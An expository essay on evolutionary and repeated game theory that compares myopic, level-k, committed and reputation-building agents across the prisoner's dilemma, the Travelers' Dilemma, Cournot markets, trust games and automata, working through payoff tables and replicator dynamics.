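# How agents with more sophisticated decision procedures fare against naive or myopic ones

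## What counts as sophisticated, what counts as naive, and how success is measured

Game theory is the study of situations in which one party's outcome depends on what other parties choose. The parties, or agents, may be people, firms, states, animals or computer programs. An agent's decision procedure is how it gets from what it knows to what it does. Some agents follow a fixed rule, and some choose whatever gives the best immediate result. Others predict their partner's choice, plan for the partner's reaction, commit themselves in advance, or find out what kind of agent they have met. Agents with very different procedures often share one population.

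More sophisticated agents often do better than naive ones, but not reliably, and their presence can leave everyone, themselves included, better or worse off. This matters most in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by not cooperating, although all do better if all cooperate. The question is which mixtures of agents sustain cooperation in these games, and why.

### The prisoner's dilemma

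The standard social dilemma has two players, who each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the example of two countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if both barriers went, yet each is better off keeping its own, whatever the other does. The usual payoffs are these, with the row player's first:

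| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore the better choice in either case, but two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, since 5 and 0 average only 2.5.

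In the repeated game, the same two players meet round after round and add up their payoffs. Players can respond to a defection in later rounds, which makes conditional strategies possible. The best known is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Repetition alone does not make cooperation rational. As Axelrod explains, if both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Both can foresee that, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument does not hold when the players don't know which round will be the last.

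### Seven ways of choosing

Agents in these games differ in at least the following respects.

| Ability | What the agent does with it | In the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Acts the same way whatever happens | Always cooperates, or always defects |
| Myopic best response | Takes the highest immediate payoff, given what others are doing | Always defects |
| Memory of past play | Lets its move depend on earlier moves | Plays tit-for-tat |
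| Model of the opponent | Predicts the opponent's choice from how the opponent reasons | Expects a defection in a known last round |
| Planning for reactions | Counts what its move will lead the opponent to do later | Cooperates with tit-for-tat to avoid retaliation |
| Commitment | Binds its own future choice, and lets the other know | Makes a binding offer to cooperate if the partner does |
| Recognition of type | Tells what kind of agent the partner is before acting | Cooperates only with copies of itself |

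An agent counts as sophisticated if it has at least one of the last four. By that definition, tit-for-tat is not sophisticated, because it remembers only one move and does not model its partner.

An agent can have one of the abilities in the table without the others, so calling it "more sophisticated" means little without saying in which respect. A program that compares its partner's code with its own, character by character, can recognise a copy without predicting or planning anything. A device that nobody can switch off has a perfect commitment but no foresight. An excellent predictor that cannot bind itself may foresee mutual defection and be unable to prevent it, because its promises aren't credible. Agents with the same ability can also use it differently. On meeting a copy of itself, an agent that follows causal decision theory takes the copy's choice as fixed, while one that follows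 functional decision theory treats both choices as the output of a single procedure.

Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, separates two parts of naivety in the models that economists and biologists use for large populations. Players do not understand that their own behaviour may affect what their opponents do later, and they ignore the possibility that their opponents are adjusting their behaviour just as they are. Such players treat the world as stationary even though their own changes of mind are evidence that it isn't. Mailath defends these assumptions as a way to keep the models solvable, and adds that they suit large populations better than small ones, where each player would presumably notice that its own behaviour affects the others.

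### Why a myopic best-responder never cooperates here

Suppose a myopic best-responder thinks its partner will cooperate this round with probability q. Cooperating brings 3q on average, and defecting brings 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting therefore brings 1 + q more, which is positive for every q between 0 and 1.

Repeating the game doesn't change this calculation. A myopic agent may remember every past move and predict its partner's next one perfectly, but the past affects its decision only through q, and no value of q makes cooperation the better reply. The effect of today's move on tomorrow's could give it a reason to cooperate, but it ignores that effect. Against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, it earns 5 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 14. Steady cooperation would have earned it 30. A planner who knew that the partner was playing tit-for-tat, and knew when the game would end, could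 earn 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last.

So in this game a myopic best-responder behaves just like an unconditional defector, but in other games the two behave differently. Mailath describes a team in which each worker chooses high or low effort. Low effort pays 3 for certain, while high effort pays 5 if the others also work hard and 0 if they do not. A myopic worker picks high effort whenever the chance that the others will too is above 3/5. Myopia is therefore an obstacle to joint effort in a social dilemma, but not where joint effort is already the best immediate reply.

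### Three measures of success

Whether sophistication "pays" depends on what one counts, and at least three measures are in use.

The simplest measure of success is whether an agent outscores its partner. An unconditional defector never scores less than its partner, since in every round it gets either the same or 5 points more. Tit-for-tat at best ties with its partner, because it defects only after its partner has defected.

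A second measure is the average payoff an agent earns across the whole population it lives in, and the two measures can rank the same agent very differently. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalyzed the scores from Axelrod's first computer tournament, in which each of 14 programs played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat came first on points, with an average of 504 per encounter, but last on encounters won, with none. The program that won the most encounters, twelve, came eleventh on points, with an average of 328. Across all the entries, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45.

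Rapoport and colleagues point out that football leagues and chess tournaments rank players by results, not by goals scored or pieces taken, and find it odd that Axelrod did otherwise. The comparison seems weak. A goal matters to a football team because it helps win the match, whereas a payoff in game theory is by definition what the player wants, and a trading country that gets 3 is no worse off because its partner also got 3. But they are right that who wins depends on the measure, and that anyone who calls a strategy "effective" should say which measure they mean.

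Average payoff depends on the opponents as well as the agent, so a high score against one population is weak evidence of how the agent will do against another. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025) describes simulations of more than 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments, where strategies that had excelled under Axelrod's conditions often failed against more varied opponents.

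The last measure is whether a type of agent survives in a population where successful types spread. An agent that relies on exploiting weak opponents will eventually run short of them, while one that does well among its own kind will meet more of its own kind.

### When successful types spread

The usual model is the replicator dynamics. Let xᵢ be the share of type i in a large population, πᵢ the average payoff of that type at the current shares, and π̄ the average over everyone. Then

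$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})$$

Types that earn more than the average become more common and the others become rarer, at a rate proportional to the gap. The equation began in biology, with payoffs standing for offspring. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* notes that agents who copy whoever is doing better also follow it on average, as does a learner who leans towards actions that earned high payoffs before. None of these processes requires anyone to know why a type succeeds.

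Under this equation, a type whose share is zero stays at zero, however well it would have done, so new strategies never appear. The outcome can also depend on the population's starting mix. In Mailath's team of workers, high effort takes over if more than 3/5 of them start with it and dies out if fewer do.

The same thing happens with tit-for-tat and unconditional defectors. Suppose each encounter lasts ten rounds. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and score 30 each, while two defectors score 10 each. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat player, the defector gets 5 in the first round and both get 1 in each of the other nine, so the defector scores 14 and the tit-for-tat player scores 9.

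If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat and pairs form at random, the averages are

- for tit-for-tat, 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x
- for defectors, 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x

These are equal when 17x = 1, so tit-for-tat earns more once its share passes 1/17, or about 6%. That share is its invasion threshold, the level a type must reach before it earns more than the types already present.

| Share playing tit-for-tat | Average for tit-for-tat | Average for defectors |
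|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.21 | 10.04 |
| 5% | 10.05 | 10.20 |
| 10% | 11.10 | 10.40 |
| 50% | 19.50 | 12.00 |
| 90% | 27.90 | 13.60 |

In every row, the defector beats tit-for-tat 14 to 9 when they meet, but above the threshold the defector still goes extinct. It wins those meetings by 5 points, while two tit-for-tat players who meet each earn 20 points more than two defectors who meet. Meetings between tit-for-tat players become common as the strategy spreads. Below the threshold, they are too rare to make up for what tit-for-tat loses to defectors in the first round.

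In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues give the threshold for any two types as (d − b)/(a − b − c + d). For tit-for-tat and a defector, a is what tit-for-tat earns against itself, b is what it earns against a defector, c is what a defector earns against it, and d is what a defector earns against another defector. With the default payoffs and n rounds, the threshold is 1/(2n − 3), which is one third for three rounds and about 0.5% for a hundred. With two rounds or fewer, tit-for-tat doesn't earn more at any share.

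The threshold is also low in large part because the payoffs are mild. Rapoport and colleagues reproduce a harsher prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gains 50 and its victim loses 50, while players gain only 1 each from mutual cooperation and lose 1 each from mutual defection. With these payoffs in the same formula, tit-for-tat has no chance at ten rounds, and at a hundred rounds it still needs to make up about a quarter of the population.

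A single newcomer in a large population is far below the 6% threshold, but in a small population it can cross the threshold by luck. Nowak and colleagues modelled a population of fixed size N in which one individual at a time reproduces, with higher earners more likely to do so, and its offspring replaces an individual picked at random. A newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage would take over with probability 1/N. They proved that when payoffs only slightly influence reproduction, a single tit-for-tat player among defectors has a better chance than this in a sufficiently large population, provided the threshold is below one third. In the ten-round game, a population of four is large enough. When payoffs have a stronger influence, the newcomer is again at a disadvantage in very large populations, because selection against it while it is rare becomes too strong for luck to overcome.

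### Stable against whom?

Biologists call a type evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a small number of newcomers cannot displace it. Formally, no other type may earn more against the resident than the resident earns against itself. If another type earns exactly as much, the resident must earn more against that newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself.

A population of unconditional defectors is stable against tit-for-tat newcomers, because defectors score 10 against each other and the newcomers score only 9 against them. A tit-for-tat population is also stable against defecting newcomers, because its members score 30 against each other and the newcomers score only 14 against them. Which population exists depends on history.

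Tit-for-tat's position is weaker when other types can enter the population. An unconditional cooperator scores 30 against tit-for-tat and 30 against its own kind, so it ties on both parts of the definition. Such cooperators can therefore drift in, and defectors can exploit them, which is why populations of three types behave so differently from populations of two. If every agent can count the ten rounds, another type can outscore tit-for-tat directly. A player who follows tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects scores 32 against tit-for-tat players, who score 30 against each other, so its type spreads. Once everyone plays that way, each scores 28, and a newcomer who defects from the ninth round on scores 30 against them.

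## Reasoning about what others will do

The newcomer that defects from the ninth round on has reasoned one step further than the players it displaces. They defect in the tenth round because they expect cooperation until then, and the newcomer defects in the ninth because it expects them to defect in the tenth. Whether extra steps of reasoning benefit the player who takes them, and how they affect cooperation, depends on the game and the other players.

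### Level-k reasoning

Economists often model chains of prediction as level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps. A level-0 player follows a habit or picks at random, without thinking about its partner. A level-1 player assumes its partner is level 0 and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player assumes its partner is level 1, and so on. No player considers that its partner might reason as deeply as it does.

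Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, uses a game called the Travelers' Dilemma. Two players each name a whole number from 0 to 200. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Against a level-0 player who picks at random, the best number is 196 (197 does equally well). If level 1 names 196, level 2 undercuts it with 195 and level 3 names 194. The payoffs to the row player are then:

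| | Against level 1 | Against level 2 | Against level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** (names 196) | 196 | 193 | 192 |
| **Level 2** (names 195) | 197 | 195 | 192 |
| **Level 3** (names 194) | 196 | 196 | 194 |

A player does best by reasoning exactly one step ahead of its opponent. Level 3 does no better against level 1 than another level-1 player would, because it undercuts by more than necessary. When two players reason to the same depth, they also earn less the deeper they go. Two level-1 players get 196 each, while two level-197 players would both name 0 and get nothing. Both naming 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

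In the related cognitive hierarchy model, each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true proportions. In the experiments that Mohlin cites, most people reason at level 1 or 2, and very few reason at level 3 or higher.

### Being right and being smart

In *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, Stahl (1991) looked for an evolutionary justification for game theorists' assumption that players are perfectly rational, but didn't find one. Selection would justify the assumption if deeper reasoning reliably gave players an advantage, because the population would then fill with ever deeper reasoners.

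Stahl's population contains "dumb" players, who always play one fixed strategy, and several grades of smart ones. A smart-n player knows how common every lower grade is and what its members will do, but cannot predict others of its own grade. Everyone plays the same two-player game, and types grow in proportion to their payoffs. If only one strategy survives when players repeatedly rule out choices that no reasonable belief could justify, the smart players work out that strategy and play it. Some dumb players always play it anyway, and they earn exactly as much.

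In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player who can model its partner to any depth concludes that it should defect, so it scores the same as a player who always defects without reasoning. Stahl proved more generally that if the population's overall play settles down, no grade of smartness dies out and none takes over. Even if play never settles, dumb players survive as long as there is a highest grade of smartness.

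Thinking may also cost something. Under the replicator dynamics, the ratio between two types' shares changes according to the difference in their payoffs:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j} = \pi_i - \pi_j$$

If a reasoner and a born defector both defect, but thinking lowers the reasoner's payoff by c, the ratio of reasoners to defectors shrinks in proportion to e^(−ct), and the reasoners disappear however small c is. Stahl notes that if this loss keeps rising steeply enough with smartness, there is a highest level of smartness that can survive.

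These results depend on the game never changing and on some players being born with the right strategy. Stahl anticipated this objection and replied that a dumb player could have a separate fixed response for each game. But with M strategies in each of N games, there are M^N possible types of such players. Ten games with two strategies each allow 1,024 types, but a hundred allow about 10³⁰, more than any population could include.

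### Why different depths persist

Mohlin's model leaves out the players with fixed strategies, and selection acts on depth of reasoning, which each player carries from game to game. The outcome depends on the kind of game, even when deeper reasoning carries no penalty.

In coordination games, where the best reply is to do what the partner does, every level from 1 upwards chooses the same action. Level 0 dies out, and the other levels keep their initial proportions relative to one another. In games like Hawk-Dove, where fighting is worthwhile only if the partner will yield, the rarer action does better. No population with a single level is stable, and several levels usually coexist. The deepest reasoners have a consistent advantage only in games like the Travelers' Dilemma, where the best reply to each strategy is a slightly more cunning one.

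Random players can even do well in a game with a single equilibrium. These are the row player's payoffs in one of Mohlin's examples:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing A** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Choosing B** | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Choosing C** | 3 | 3 | 1 |

In equilibrium both players choose C. But the best reply to a random partner is B, so level-1 players choose B and get nothing when they meet each other. A random player gets 5/3 on average against them. A population of only these two types settles at 15/19 random players, or about 79%. A deeper reasoner could exploit the level-1 players by choosing C, but under the cognitive hierarchy model it also chooses B if it thinks random players outnumber level-1 players by more than nine to one.

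Shallow reasoners have another advantage when depth is visible. In this version of Mohlin's model, a deeper player can see how a shallower partner thinks, but the shallower one cannot see upwards. Equals recognise each other and play the equilibrium. In a Travelers' Dilemma with numbers from 0 to 7 and a bonus and penalty of 1.5, the payoffs once level 0 has died out are:

| | Against level 1 | Against level 2 | Against level 3 |
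|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Level 2** | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Level 3** | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

When players of different levels meet, the one who reasons more deeply wins, but two players of the same level drive each other down to zero, so each level does well while it is rare. With these payoffs, the population settles at about 19% level 1, 10% level 2 and 71% level 3. Mohlin reports a different mix, which doesn't follow from the stated payoffs. A level-1 player benefits because its partner can count on it to name a fairly high number and needs to undercut it only slightly. Noisy learners can gain similarly by reacting less.

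The result depends on the assumption that players at the same level play the equilibrium, although Mohlin reports similar results under two alternatives. A larger limitation is that Mohlin solves each kind of game separately and doesn't measure how often people or animals face each kind. A realistic mixture of games would plausibly produce mostly shallow reasoners, but this is an inference. The published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (2012), also extends the finding that levels coexist to players who learn from past play.

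### When the games keep changing

Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, answer Stahl with a model in which new situations keep arising. In their simplest case, one player chooses left or right, and a second player then picks one of two outcomes on that side. The first player knows its own payoff from each outcome, but not what the second player wants.

Suppose that if the first player goes left, the second player chooses between outcomes worth 10 and 1 to the first player, and if it goes right, between outcomes worth 8 and 5. Left is the better choice only if the second player prefers the outcome worth 10 to the one worth 1. A first player that knows nothing about those preferences can only guess, and will be wrong half the time. If it has seen second players choose between the same two outcomes in another game, it knows which way to go.

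Preferences are worth learning because there are far fewer of them than there are games. A hundred outcomes can fill a game's four places in 100 million ways but form only 4,950 pairs. In the model, a new outcome arrives in each period n, and the population plays about n^α games before the next outcome arrives. Each arrival adds about n pairs to learn, so a player can learn preferences fast enough to keep up if α is above 1. The number of possible games grows as n⁴, while the number played so far grows no faster than n^(α+1). If α is below 3, nearly every game is therefore new to a player who has to learn games one at a time.

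Robalino and Robson proved that when novelty arrives at an intermediate rate, a type that learns others' preferences and replies optimally takes over completely. This holds even if thinking slightly lowers that type's payoff in every game and its naive rivals play perfectly the second time they meet a game. If novelty arrives faster, no type can learn quickly enough to keep up. Naive players may do better if it arrives more slowly, because they have seen most games before and avoid the loss from thinking.

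Stahl's lucky player can't succeed here. For any sequence of games, some fixed rule would give the right answer every time, but nobody could pick that rule without knowing the sequence. Qi and Vul, in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, likewise argue that the games that theorists usually study are too simple for players to need a model of other minds. I find this a convincing reply to Stahl, but it isn't a reason to expect cooperation. The winning type uses backward induction, working back from the last move, and in many games the resulting solution is bad for everyone.

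Penalties for complexity can also favour the general reasoner. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, compares players who always take a fixed action with players who compute a best reply. In a single game, any penalty for computing makes the fixed equilibrium action the only stable strategy, much as in the calculation above. Across several games, fixed players also incur a penalty for each separate action they store. If the penalty is ε_P for each action and ε_R for the ability to compute, a fixed player with K different actions incurs Kε_P, while a general reasoner incurs ε_R + ε_P. The reasoner's penalty is smaller whenever ε_R is less than (K − 1)ε_P.

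In DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations of two games, the reasoners won when the penalty for storing an action was 100 or 200 times the penalty for the ability to compute. They chose roughly the smallest storage penalty that made reasoners win almost every time, and they concede the ratio may look unrealistic. The simulations therefore show that such penalties can favour general reasoning, but not how often they do.

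The reasoners in this model also put some positive or negative weight on their partner's payoff, and their partner knows it. With a high enough storage cost, they reached the highest total payoffs when each player's effort harmed the other in up to 70% of games. When it did so in 90% of games, total payoffs were close to the lowest possible.

### Unravelling from a known end

Deeper prediction is most clearly harmful in games with a known end. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a player who starts defecting one round earlier than everyone else always gains 2 points, as the ninth-round newcomer did. Once everyone copies that player, they all score 2 points less than before. After ten such steps, nobody cooperates and everyone scores 10 instead of 30.

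The same thing happens in the centipede game, which Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, break down into levels. Two players take turns to pass or take. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with every pass, and a player who takes ends the game and keeps the larger share. Level 0 here simply aims for its own highest payoff and ignores what the partner might do. With six steps, numbered from 0 to 5, the levels play as follows:

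| Level of both players | First player takes at step | Second player takes at step | Final pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Every extra level of reasoning halves the pot.

People in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually keep cooperating until the last few rounds. *Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) offers an explanation that doesn't assume thinking takes effort. In its model, players don't know at first how long the game will last. A player who looks k steps ahead learns when the game will end once k rounds remain. Each player has a probability p of seeing how far ahead their partner looks.

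Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection 1, and lone defection 6, with 0 for the victim, and that p is one half. A one-step player cooperates until the last round. A three-step player normally defects in the last two, but starts a round earlier if it sees that its partner also looks three steps ahead. Over the last three rounds, they score:

| | One-step partner | Three-step partner |
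|---|---|---|
| **One-step player** | 11 | 6 |
| **Three-step player** | 12 | 5 |

Each type does better when the other is common, and the population settles at half of each. Short-sighted agents survive because a partner who recognises them has no reason to defect early. Both types average 8.5 over these rounds, compared with 11 if nobody looked more than one step ahead, but they still cooperate in all the earlier rounds.

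This balance requires p to be between about 0.31 and 0.8. If players recognise each other too rarely, they gain too little from being short-sighted, and if they do so too reliably, they defect earlier and earlier to pre-empt each other. When mutual cooperation pays only 3 and thinking ahead carries no penalty, no value of p sustains the balance. Heller also found that a population of unconditional defectors is stable, so partial visibility can preserve cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

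Mistakes in reasoning can also stop the unravelling. In the model of Saponara and colleagues, players may deviate from the best reply at each step of their reasoning. Some err in either direction, some only towards taking earlier, and some only towards taking later, where the payoffs are higher. The last group, which has a positive bias, did best. With the error rate fitted to one set of human experiments, about 19% per step, a simplified version of the model settled at 60% positively biased level-1 reasoners and 40% players who did not reason at all. Players who fully followed backward induction nearly disappeared.

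This result depends on errors in reasoning and a fast-growing pot. In Rand and Nowak's earlier model, which had no such errors, full backward induction won under strong selection. The bias also made little difference in four-step games, and it helped over a wider range of error rates in eight-step games than in six-step games. Because Saponara and colleagues fitted the error rate to human play, the model's resemblance to human play is only weak evidence that people evolved this way.

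### When prediction helps cooperation

Better prediction changes nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but it can matter in Mailath's team of workers. With two workers, a level-1 worker who expects its partner to choose at random chooses low effort, because high effort yields 2.5 on average and low effort yields 3 for certain. A level-2 worker expects this and also chooses low effort, as does every level above it. If level 0 instead works hard by habit, every higher level works hard as well, so whether the higher levels reach the good outcome or the bad one depends on how level 0 behaves.

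Prediction helps most when an agent also plans for its partner's reactions and no round is known to be the last. With the usual payoffs, an agent that plans ahead and correctly predicts that its partner will play tit-for-tat does best by cooperating in every round, as long as the chance of another round is always above two thirds.

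## Committing first against an opponent who adapts

A planner who cooperates with tit-for-tat is adjusting to a partner whose rule is fixed, and the partner benefits without planning anything. When only one of two agents adjusts, the other often gets the outcome it prefers. Whether this helps cooperation depends on what the fixed agent has committed to and how the adjusting agent prefers to respond.

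### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms sell the same product, have no costs, and receive a price of 12 minus their total output. If one firm makes q units, the other's most profitable output is (12 − q)/2. If both keep adjusting to each other, they settle at 4 units each, because 4 is the best reply to 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

Now suppose one firm commits to producing c units. The other responds with (12 − c)/2 units, which leaves a price of (12 − c)/2. The committed firm earns c(12 − c)/2, which is highest at c = 6. The responder then cuts back to 3 units, so the committed firm earns 18 and the responder 9. Economists call 18 the committed firm's Stackelberg payoff, the most a player can get by committing to an action first when the other responds optimally.

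The payoffs to the row firm are:

| | Against a responder | Against a committed firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Responder** | 16 | 9 |
| **Committed to 6 units** | 18 | 0 |

The commitment has to be binding, because once the responder has settled on 3 units, the leader would earn 20.25 by switching to 4.5. If it switches, the responder adjusts too, and both firms drift back to 4 units. *Stackelberg games with the third party* (2024) finds the same incentive to deviate in a repeated market, and adds an outside party that fines the leader enough to make deviating unprofitable.

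The market is also a social dilemma, since both firms would earn 18 if each made only 3 units. But a firm can't bring this about by committing to 3 units. The responder would make 4.5 units and earn 20.25, leaving the committed firm with 13.5.

If pairs form at random and a share x of firms are committed to 6 units, committed firms average 18 − 18x and responders average 16 − 7x. Under the replicator dynamics, the population settles where these are equal, at x = 2/11, or about 18%. Both types then average about 14.7, less than the 16 all firms earned before any could commit. A milder commitment, to 5 units, lowers the average further, to 14.5, because committed firms lose less when they meet each other and so spread to 40% of the population.

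### What a commitment can achieve

A commitment works by changing what the other agent wants to do. In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, it can't do that to a myopic best-responder, which defects whatever its partner does. The committed player's best choice is therefore to defect as well, and its Stackelberg payoff is 1, no more than it would get without commitment. (A binding offer to cooperate only if the partner does is another matter, because it makes the partner's payoff depend on the partner's own choice.)

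A trust game has a different result. A customer decides whether to buy from a shop, and the shop decides whether to be honest. With the customer's payoff first, suppose the payoffs are:

| | Shop is honest | Shop cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer buys** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Customer stays away** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A customer gains by buying if the chance that the shop is honest is above 1/3. A shop that is free to choose would cheat anyone who bought, so nobody buys and each side gets 1. If the shop can commit to honesty, the customer buys and each side gets 3. Cooperation works here because the customer cannot exploit an honest shop.

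The shop could do even better by committing to be honest just over a third of the time. Customers would still buy, but their average payoff would be barely more than 1, while the shop's would be about 4.3. Even when a commitment creates cooperation, the side that makes it may keep nearly all the gain.

### Reputation as a substitute for commitment

Few agents can bind themselves outright, but a patient one may be able to get nearly the same payoff by building a reputation. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, considered one long-lived player who plays the same simultaneous-move game against a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all previous play. The opponents also think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is of a type that always takes its Stackelberg action. In any Nash equilibrium,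 the long-lived player then gets at least close to its Stackelberg payoff, and any shortfall vanishes as the player becomes more patient.

The proof, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, sets out in a few lines, counts how often opponents can be wrong. Suppose the shop chooses its quality each morning, and everyone learns by evening whether it was honest, even if nobody bought. Customers start with a 1% belief that the shop is of a type that is always honest. Let μ be this probability and p the chance that today's customer gives to the shop being honest today, for whatever reason. After an honest day, Bayes' rule gives

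$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{\mu}{p}$$

A customer stays away only if p is at most 1/3, and an honest day then at least triples μ. If μ starts at 1%, it can triple only four times without exceeding 100%. In any equilibrium, therefore, a shop that is always honest loses at most four customers. If μ starts at one in a million, the shop loses at most twelve.

Those lost days matter less to a more patient shop. Let δ be the weight the shop gives to each day relative to the day before. If the four lost days come first, its average payoff is (1 − δ⁴) + 3δ⁴, which is 2.92 when δ is 0.99 but only about 1.13 when δ is 0.5. A rational shop need not be honest every day in equilibrium, but it must earn at least this much on average, since it could always choose constant honesty. *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) gives the general form of the bound.

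In the prisoner's dilemma the theorem guarantees very little, because the Stackelberg payoff is 1. The theorem also depends heavily on its other conditions. In an ordinary trust game, a customer who stays away doesn't find out whether the shop would have been honest. Every customer may then stay away forever, so the shop never gets a chance to show that it is honest. This is why Fudenberg and Levine say the result needs modification when the players do not move simultaneously.

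The opponents also have to be short-lived. Wolitzky explains that a long-lived opponent may suspect that the player will keep to its Stackelberg action only until the opponent gives in, and will then start punishing the opponent. Past consistency can't disprove this, because the opponent has not yet given in. Even with short-lived opponents, the player eventually loses its reputation if they see its actions only through noisy signals, because a player with a secure reputation gains by deviating occasionally.

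Two other papers describe cases where customers or partners can leave. In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024), play can end permanently, with a probability that depends on what both sides do. Even a very patient player may then gain little from building a reputation, because the relationship may not last long enough to make the effort worthwhile. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) examines cases where participation is optional and any action that would attract customers might also be taken as a sign of bad intent. For example, a mechanic who recommends a necessary but expensive repair may look just like one who overcharges. Concern for reputation can then leave the long-lived player worse off.

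Reputation can also prevent the unravelling that backward induction predicts. Wolitzky describes results from 1982 by Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts on games with a known last round. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players cooperate until the last few rounds if each has a small chance of being committed to tit-for-tat. In a market where one incumbent faces a series of possible entrants, a small chance that the incumbent always fights keeps entrants out until near the end. If an entrant gains as much from entering unopposed as it loses from a fight, a 1% chance is enough to confine entry to at most the last seven periods, however long the game is.

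The incumbent's reputation protects its profits at the entrants' expense, while a reputation for tit-for-tat benefits both players. The outcome depends on which committed types the players consider possible. For example, a small chance that the incumbent never fights would not deter entrants. Wolitzky adds that in games between long-lived players, a suitably chosen type can support almost any payoffs above those of a one-round equilibrium. The tit-for-tat result therefore shows that reputation can sustain cooperation, but not that it usually will.

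### The tyranny of the weak

An agent may also be rigid because it is too simple to adapt. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) studied a repeated game between an unlimited reasoner and a player that can use only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's reply determines the next state. They found that the simpler player can sometimes "blackmail" the more rational one, and called this the tyranny of the weak.

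Their theorem applies to automata that are connected, meaning that some sequence of replies leads from any state to any other. Fortnow and Whang explain in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* that this rules out "vengeful" machines, which punish an opponent forever for a mistake it could not have known to avoid. Payoffs are averages over an endless game, so early losses don't count. Under these conditions the reasoner has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other whichever machine it faces. The reasoner experiments until it has learned how the machine works, then plays the best reply.

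A simple player who expects this can choose its machine accordingly. Consider one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that works as follows:

- In state A it defects. If the opponent cooperates anyway, it moves to state B. Otherwise it stays in A.
- In state B it cooperates. If the opponent cooperates too, it returns to A. If the opponent defects, it defects for five rounds whatever happens, and then returns to A.

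An opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns 0 and 3 alternately, an average of 1.5 per round. Always defecting earns 1 per round, and cooperating in A but defecting in B earns 0, then 5, then 1 five times, an average of about 1.43. When the opponent always cooperates, the machine averages 4. A rational opponent therefore accepts 1.5, even though mutual cooperation would give each player 3.

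The blackmail works only on an opponent that looks ahead. A myopic best-responder defects in every round, so the machine never leaves state A and both players get 1. The myopic player therefore gets even less than the bad bargain would have given it.

Gilboa and Samet also show that the weaker player has no such advantage in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The reasoner can limit any finite automaton to the payoff that the weaker player could have guaranteed itself. Blackmail fails here because it requires an outcome that both players prefer to conflict, which a zero-sum game doesn't have.

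The simpler player seems to benefit from its rigidity rather than its simplicity. In Monte (2014), *Incentive constraints in games with bounded memory*, a player with limited memory faces a fully rational one in a repeated coordination game. The forgetful player makes the best choice it can at every point, given what it believes about the past, and the simpler player's advantage, known as the tyranny of the weak, disappears.

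The theorem assumes endless play, so it leaves out how long the reasoner may need to learn a good reply. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that defects until its opponent plays one particular sequence of moves, like a password. If the machine has n states, the password can be n − 1 moves long, and finding it can take about 2^(n−1) rounds, which is more than a million for a machine with 21 states. They also show that the theorem does not extend to all opponents that are efficient computer programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, some of these programs have a best reply that no computable strategy can come close to, even after a period of learning.

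### When both sides are committed

Commitment is valuable partly because the other side yields, so two committed agents may both lose. If both firms commit to 6 units, the price falls to zero. Two copies of the blackmailing machine defect on each other forever, because each stays in state A until the other cooperates.

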